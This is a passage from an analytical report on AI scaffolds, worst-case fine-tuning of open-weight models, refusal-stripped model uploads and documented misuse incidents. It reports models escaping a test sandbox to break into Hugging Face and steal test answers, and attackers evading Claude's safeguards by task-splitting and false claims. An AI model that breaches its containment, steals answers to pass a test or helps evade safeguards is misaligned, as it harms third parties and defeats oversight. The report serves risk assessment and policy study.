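A fairer test compares the same two scaffolds across models. OpenHands is a full-featured scaffold with tools for editing, browsing and running code, while mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python. Hu and colleagues report that OpenHands solved 13.6 percentage points more of the tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Guo and colleagues' figures, its lead falls to 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.8 with Opus 4.5. Having less room to improve at higher scores doesn't explain the fall, because the lead also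 shrank as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, from about 29 per cent with the oldest of these models to about 3 per cent with the newest. The Opus 4.5 comparison is the least certain, because mini-SWE-agent's score came from a setting that allowed long reasoning, and it was 2.4 points lower with less reasoning.

On other tasks, the newest models' scores still vary widely with the scaffold. Guo and colleagues also examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes jobs by typing commands into a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0 and 76.4 per cent depending on the scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4 and 80.2 per cent. Of the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, 14 varied by 10 points or more. Different teams submitted these results with different settings, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.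 Better models also made a big difference. In one fixed scaffold, the score rose from 35.2 per cent with GPT-5 to 64.7 per cent with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Hu and colleagues ran ten open-weight models of varying strength from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. When the task was to repair a reported bug, OpenCode mostly helped the weaker models, and its advantage shrank as the models improved. When the task was to write a whole program or use an unfamiliar codebase, OpenCode could instead help the stronger models more, because only they could use its extra features reliably. The models ran without extended reasoning and were allowed fewer steps than usual for writing programs, so the pattern may reverse at a different point in practice. Starace's results look similar, in that the gap for Opus nearly vanished on easy questions and widened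 on hard ones.

Davidson and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in 2023. Step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* likewise cites an experiment in which models with 2 to 3 billion parameters sometimes performed worse with a minimal scaffold than with plain prompting.

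The most likely explanation is that developers now train models to do what early scaffolds did. Guo and colleagues describe this trend, and a model that already checks its own repairs gains little from a scaffold that tells it to. Scaffolds are then most useful on longer and harder tasks that the model can only sometimes complete. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the growing complexity of commercial scaffolds to argue that no improvement in the model can replace a scaffold's feedback. That claim is too strong, because a scaffold of 100 lines of Python now works well for fixing bugs. But the tasks that would worry a regulator are mostly long and difficult, and nothing in these results suggests that scaffolds have stopped mattering for them.

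### Weak scaffolds in safety tests

A safety test is supposed to measure the most that a model could do if misused. A poor scaffold can only make the test underestimate that maximum, because anything the model can do with a poor scaffold it can also do with a better one. For example, if the scaffold can't show the model an error message, the model will fail tasks that it would have completed on a second try.

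Suppose a developer will withhold a model's weights if the model completes more than 70 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. If scores on those tasks matched scores on the harder GAIA questions, a tester using ReAct would record 56 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and approve the release. An outsider with a better scaffold would then get 84 per cent from the same weights. Starace also cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62 per cent with a lot.

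In cases like the trade-records test, where a script did as well as a frontier model, developers have some grounds to object if testers blame the model for what the software around it does. Testers can measure how much a new model adds by running an older one in the same scaffold. They should still record what the new model and the scaffold can do together, because the harm to a victim is the same whichever of them supplied the attacker's skill.

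Good elicitation takes time and knowledge of the model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the others. Outside testers may also have to rely on the developer for information. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it based its conclusion partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the model's expected capabilities. A regulator that receives only a score can't tell whether a low result reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation. It would also need to know which scaffolds the testers tried, how long they spent improving them and how many attempts they allowed.

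Even the best test goes out of date, because people keep improving scaffolds after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, with protections applied at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in just 10 per cent of attempts, and treating the threshold as reached once the model had passed half the tasks.

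Nobody can yet say how large a buffer should be. A 5-point buffer would have covered the difference between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent for Opus 4.5, but not the gaps that Starace found for most models on harder questions. Davidson and colleagues argue that the developer of a hosted model can use a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and restricts it when a dangerous scaffold appears. For a model with open weights, the buffer has to cover every scaffold anyone writes while the model is in use.

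## Tests that push released models towards dangerous capability

Two studies from 2025 tried to do what a determined attacker would do with a released model, but they assumed very different resources. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with at least $1 million for computing, while a group led from Princeton University assumed someone with less than $36.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated the danger of a release from how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the published version. They trained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept the resulting weights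 private.

The imagined attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. But they knew how to train models, had good reinforcement learning software, could collect specialised data and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on difficult science questions. They then trained it in each subject. The biology training used specialist questions and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and gave the model a web browser. The hacking training used 264 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a program or file to find hidden text. The researchers kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

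The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how gpt-oss compared.

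| Biology test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on rarely published know-how | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |

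The fine-tuned model beat human experts on the written answers but not at finding errors in procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. Someone with far less money could probably get some of that improvement, since removing refusals is cheap and scaffolds ordinarily include a browser.

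The hacking results hardly changed. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model, including o3, completed an attack on any of them without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model did not use it 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

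OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either subject. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### An attacker with $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The attacker had an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and a published scaffold for solving hacking puzzles. The researchers ruled out expert advice and help from stronger models, so any improvement had to come from the model's own successes and failures. Hacking suits this approach because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

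The researchers tried five kinds of change:

- making more attempts at the same task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise the task instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

They compared the five on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The unmodified system solved an average of 58 per cent in a single attempt. Revising the instructions helped most, and the best result within the eight hours was more than 40 per cent above this baseline. That implies a score of over 81 per cent, or at least 29 puzzles instead of about 21.

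Part of this gain comes from counting several attempts instead of one. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in three of 12 recorded runs. Its chance of success in one run is 25 per cent. If an attacker draws five of those 12 runs at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 per cent:

1 − (ways to choose 5 of the 9 failures ÷ ways to choose 5 of all 12 runs) = 1 − 126/792 ≈ 0.84

An attacker who can run the model five times succeeds far more often than one who runs it once, even though the model learns nothing between runs. Revising the instructions also worked better than simply repeating the run, so retries do not explain the whole improvement.

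Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful attempts improved its results on puzzles it had not practised. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times. Both fine-tuning and redesigning the workflow used a lot of computing, because the attacker had to generate practice attempts and test many versions. An attacker with a small computing budget could use it more efficiently on the target itself.

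This requires a target that the attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on their own computer. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. Against such a target, the attacker has to prepare the model in advance and succeed at the first attempt, so the gain of more than 40 per cent does not apply.

### Why OpenAI found so little to gain in hacking

It seems odd that $36 of computing achieved more in hacking than OpenAI's far more elaborate effort. The two studies differed in several ways:

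| | Wallace and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Computing budget | At least $1 million | Under $36 |
| Attacker's skill | Expert in training models, able to collect specialised data | Able to run and adjust published software, with no outside expertise |
| Hardest hacking test | Professional puzzles and simulated networks | High-school puzzles for the main comparison |
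| Starting score | Success within 12 attempts | Success in one attempt |

The last row probably explains much of the contrast. OpenAI allowed the model 12 attempts even before fine-tuning, so its starting scores already included the benefit of retrying. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks, which left less for later modifications to add. Further fine-tuning on successful examples, or having the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

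To estimate the effect of still more attempts, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The exponent α accounts for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Every attempt counts in full if α is 1, and extra attempts help less if it is smaller. The curve suggests that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles. Someone searching a program for flaws in private might make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

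Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and steps until scores stop rising, and that testers show they have done so. Published tests at the time stopped at a fixed number of attempts, such as 12 for o3 and 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Retries have since become very cheap with some open-weight models. AISI calculated in 2026 that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run on its 32-step simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 30 runs with the DeepSeek model for $36. It was less capable than the Claude model, but a tester who allowed both the same number of attempts would miss its price advantage.

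The two budgets also represent different groups of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Few of those actors could match OpenAI's imagined attacker. At the price Wei and colleagues used, $1 million would buy about 220,000 hours on an H100. That is roughly a tenth of the 2.1 million hours the original training took, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

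### How far to trust a developer's own worst case

OpenAI used its best internal training methods, which few outsiders have, so most modifiers would probably achieve less. But its result is not the maximum possible. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of finding new flaws in real software, and that their scaffolds were simple. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. A well-funded modifier could improve on each of these, and would have years to do it.

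OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so it had a reason to accept a reassuring answer. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods, and gave them a draft, some unpublished details and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, it tried stronger scaffolds and added a test of whether the model could find errors in laboratory procedures. The review improved the study, but reviewing methods is a weaker check than having an independent team try to beat the result.

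Like the experiments on refusals, the study measured test scores, not actual harm. OpenAI's definition of High in biology depends on how much a novice gains from the model, but no novices took part. Wallace and colleagues argue that a poor score in hacking is strong evidence that a model lacks necessary skills, while a good score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. The failures on the simulated networks were therefore better evidence about danger in 2025 than the successes in biology.

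*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

### Added risk over what is already public

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss also relied on marginal risk, the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A new model adds little risk if attackers can already download one just as capable. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did without the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public but would not advance it substantially.

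This conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and their scores supported the finding that gpt-oss would add little. SecureBio finished its analysis before those releases, so DeepSeek was the only open-weight rival in its tests, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did better. If OpenAI had completed its comparison earlier, gpt-oss might have looked like a larger advance.

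The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what someone could get by modifying those models. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, so it strengthens the conclusion that the added risk was small.

Gpt-oss performed below o3, which shows that it was probably under OpenAI's danger threshold, regardless of what other models people could download. The comparison doesn't show whether gpt-oss gave attackers something new. The version of o3 without refusals was never public, so even a model that only matched it could have done that.

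A more serious flaw in judging every release by added risk is that small increases accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raised the best public score on a test of dangerous capability by three points, every developer could truthfully report a small addition, but the score would have risen by 30 points in total. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. Tse and colleagues go further and argue for stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

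A single developer can still sensibly consider added risk, since holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But added risk is a poor basis for regulating the whole industry, because the least cautious developer would set the standard for everyone else.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

The closest repetition by another developer came in July 2026 from the AI company Thinking Machines, which had released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The altered models gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

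This test was milder than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but not to become better at biology or hacking. It also gives no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close the models came to their rivals. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tested it on hacking and weapons-related subjects. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines says that a release is not safe just because it doesn't advance the frontier, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

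Government institutes have mostly tested the leading open-weight models as released. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems.

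In a second test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, for about 20 of the 41 flaws, but Kimi K3 never did.

The institutes did not report fine-tuning Kimi K3 or building a special scaffold for it, so these scores are a lower bound on what someone who modified the model could achieve. Removing refusals would probably add little for either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given.

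The larger uncertainty is what specialised training and better scaffolds would add. No developer or institute appears to have published a test of this on the scale of OpenAI's for any of the leading open-weight models of late 2026.

OpenAI's hacking result is probably the most outdated part of its study. OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and open-weight models have since improved at such tasks. In Amazon's comparison of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent on DeepSWE, a programming test, ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. Open-weight models still did badly on Amazon's longest tasks, where Amazon's own Ergo scored 20.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Even so, someone who repeated OpenAI's training on Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost certainly start with a far more capable agent than gpt-oss, and might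 gain more from the training.

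## What modifiers have done outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests measure what someone could do with a modified model, but records of what people do with them are patchy. Public websites list models that have been modified to remove their refusals, but not what people use those models for. Developers of hosted models can monitor how their customers use them and sometimes publish what they find, but they can't see what people do with models on private computers.

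### Models shared without their refusals

The most recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers uploads to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It reports 3,471 models from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which need less memory and so can run on an ordinary computer.

The people who remove refusals are mostly different from those who make the copies. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. Three accounts, by contrast, made 52 per cent of the copies. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs its 936 models survive as further copies elsewhere. Deleting an original therefore does little to make the model unavailable.

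People published new originals faster after November 2025, when a free tool made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. They had been publishing about 89 a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes similar growth. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by refusal ablation, which edits the weights without training, up from about 600 in 2024.

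10a Labs gives no download totals. The best source for those is *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 model pages up to September 2025. An older count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is larger but measures something different.

| Count | Data up to | What it includes | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
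| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Models with refusals deliberately removed, and compressed copies | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Not given |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models whose names, labels or descriptions suggest weakened safeguards | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | About 179 million, calculated from the average per model |

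The 179 million downloads are a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list are unmodified releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, which together account for about 73 million downloads. The most downloaded, with nearly 20 million, is a Mistral model that never had safety training.

Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is a better measure, but it also has limits. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, alone had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who runs a model on a new rented machine every day adds to the total each time. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which picks up models made for interactive fiction. But the figure leaves out about a tenth of the models, for which Hugging Face gave no download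 count, and copies that people share by other routes, which nobody counts.

Most of these models descend from a few families. In 10a Labs' data, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30 per cent, and Google's Gemma and Mistral's models make up much of the rest. Versions of Chinese models made up 1 per cent of new uploads in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Qwen's general popularity, and found no sign that people who remove refusals prefer Chinese models for that purpose.

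The altered models comply with unsafe requests more often. Sokhansanj put 50 such requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80 per cent on average, and the unaltered ones with 19 per cent. But most altered models are small. About 41 per cent of those that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or gaming computer. Small models contain less knowledge that could be dangerous, so the number of altered models is a poor measure of how much danger they add.

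10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects built around these models on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It classified 25 per cent as openly malicious, meaning they were built for fraud, hacking, malware or other content that depends on missing safeguards. The other 75 per cent could be used for good or bad ends. The largest group, 37 per cent, were general chatbots. The projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or roughly seven each, so most of them probably have few users. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the projects and did not have people check its accuracy.

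Some of the demand for models without safeguards is commercial. Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on them. One, which sells erotic role-play, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. They also found 32 listings about such models on three criminal forums, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers how to build their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots. This shows that criminals want these models, but it doesn't show how much harm the models have helped them do.

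### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

The best-documented attack of this period used a hosted model with its weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

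The attackers were modifiers because they built their own scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding product. The scaffold connected Claude to existing security tools, most of them free, and kept track of the operation over several days. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

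The scaffold also helped the attackers get past Claude's safeguards. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and the scaffold divided the operation into tasks that each looked routine. Claude's weights still contained its training to refuse harmful requests, but it saw less that would trigger a refusal. A scaffold can therefore weaken safeguards in practice while raising capability, though these are usually separate problems.

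Claude was still unreliable. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the espionage group with other attackers to assess how much its scaffold contributed. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 but used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its scaffold let Claude link the stages of an attack together.

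This reading is plausible and fits the controlled comparisons in which better scaffolds raised scores on long tasks. But the risk score is not independent evidence for it, because the score already includes Anthropic's judgement of how much the model contributed and how much damage the attacker did. Nobody ran the same campaign with a weaker scaffold or without a custom one. Claude Code is itself a scaffold, so some of the effect came from the original developer's software. The comparison does rule out the simplest alternative, that the group was dangerous because it knew an unusual number of techniques.

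Most of the 832 accounts were used for less ambitious work. People used 69 per cent of them to develop attack tools such as malware with Claude, and 6.5 per cent to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

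By September 2026 the method had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar operations by state services, criminal gangs and individuals, and notes that anyone can now download a scaffold that does much of what the espionage group's did. One criminal group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the accounts of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software began to detect it. The attackers used Anthropic's ordinary models for all of this, and Anthropic found no hacking that used its most capable ones. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, not typical ones.

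### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Keeping the model from the public would protect very little if an outsider could get the same results by putting a cheap model in a good scaffold.

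Within days, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that this was largely the case. He gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the piece of code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased, along with some background. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

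The models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. The other six missed essential parts, and one of them classified the code as safe.

Fort bases his argument on the stages of the work: searching a large program for suspicious code, recognising a flaw, checking that it is real, and then either repairing it or building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. A scaffold can do much of the searching and checking, and small models are often good enough at recognising flaws. They are also cheap enough to run on every part of a program, while the user of an expensive model has to guess where to look. Fort concluded that the advantage comes from the system and the expertise built into it, and he pointed out that Anthropic's own scaffold also ranked files and tested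 results automatically.

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part of the search himself, because the models only had to judge a function already picked out for them, not find it among hundreds of thousands of files. For the OpenBSD flaw, the question also included a hint about the kind of error to look for. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, later gave several models tools and the right files but no hints, and none found either flaw. AISLE partly answered the objection with a follow-up in which a scaffold built around cheap models rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, but it did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD one.

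False alarms were another weakness. Fort gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 attempts the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Three models were wrong every time, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. At that rate, if a program had 3,000 functions and one was faulty, someone would have to check about 2,000 false alarms to find the real flaw. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the corrected function looked almost exactly like the faulty one, but even a much lower rate would create a lot of work.

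No one at AISLE built a working exploit either. The models only described how an attack might go. When Fort told them about the main practical obstacle, none produced the solution that Mythos Preview had used. Several proposed other solutions, but nobody tested them. Fort acknowledged all this. He called his results an upper limit on what the models would find unaided, and wrote that building exploits might depend more on the best models.

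Fort's experiment also doesn't match his conclusion. He sent the models single questions, with no tools and no scaffold, so it shows that small models can recognise some flaws, but it doesn't measure what a scaffold adds. AISLE's record supports his conclusion better. By its own account, AISLE had found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, using several companies' models. But AISLE sells this kind of system, and Fort is its founder and chief scientist. He gains if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Anthropic gains if they believe the opposite.

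Evidence from real software was mixed. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw. Firefox's developers credited it with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April. cURL is smaller than Firefox and unusually well checked, so neither result is conclusive. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer a month after the launch. But most attackers had no access to the model, so the month would probably have been quiet however capable it was.

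Independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic about exploits. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws remained uncertain. According to a summary of the review on jc-aiwiki, reports of new flaws had surged, but so had spending on the search, and nobody could separate the model's effect from that of the spending.

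A modifier with a good scaffold and an ordinary model can thus probably find many flaws, but in spring 2026 the model still mattered a great deal for turning a flaw into an attack. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models was making that debate irrelevant. This was somewhat premature, since in July Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at exploiting Chrome flaws. But open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking, so Anthropic's restriction gave defenders months of extra time rather than years.

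### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems over a weekend and stolen login credentials. The log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Hugging Face could not tell which model the attacker had used, but thought the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into helping or used an open-weight model with no restrictions.

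OpenAI accidentally attacked Hugging Face while testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, sets out both companies' statements. The test consisted of 898 tasks that involve turning known flaws into working exploits. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that customers would face. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected the test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

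No outsider had modified anything here, so a serious incident can begin with a frontier developer. Rules that cover only modifiers would miss such cases. OpenAI was also doing roughly what a good worst-case test requires, so a duty to run such tests needs to come with a duty to contain them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's response drew even more attention than the attack. The company first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The Stack noted that running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and other attack data inside the company.

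Willison argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may be doing the opposite, because attackers can avoid them and defenders often can't. This case supports him up to a point. GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it has so few effective safeguards, which makes it equally useful to an intruder. Developers could also give approved security teams a less restricted service without releasing any weights, and Anthropic has such a programme, according to Guru and colleagues. But a company that is attacked before it has been approved needs a model that works that day, and it can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

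### Why missing reports prove little

Nearly all the detailed cases of AI-assisted hacking come from companies that host their models. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its computers, and it says it can see only the use of Claude. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had any record of it. The victims might have noticed the intrusion, but they would have had trouble identifying the model. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model even with a log of thousands of actions.

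Suppose investigators manage to identify the model in only 2 per cent of attacks that use a privately run one. After 20 such attacks, the chance that the public has heard of none is still about two in three:

chance of no report = 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The 2 per cent figure is invented, since nobody knows the real rate, but any low rate leads to the same conclusion. An absence of reports is more reassuring about very large harms, because a catastrophic attack would set off a long investigation whichever model the attacker had used, while a fraud or a small theft would not.

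Public evidence on the use of altered models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan a bombing, and a member of a criminal forum who advised someone wanting to make scam calls to use a tool that removes refusals. No one knows, in either case, whether a model gave useful help or whether the person went any further.

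The published cases can also overstate misuse by outsiders. Developers choose the most striking ones, and security companies have products to sell. A researcher could reasonably have listed the Hugging Face attack as misuse by an outsider until OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

The espionage group chose Claude even though open-weight models were available and Anthropic could monitor its activity. It probably accepted the risk of discovery to get a more capable model. As open-weight models improve, careful attackers have more reason to switch to models that nobody monitors. The number of published cases could then fall even as attacks increase.

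## California's SB 1047 and the American laws and bills that followed

If someone modifies a released model and it then causes a disaster, a law could hold the modifier, the original developer or both responsible. California's legislature addressed this question in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have required companies that train very large models to test them, protect them and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The laws that California and New York have adopted since contain much less about modified models.

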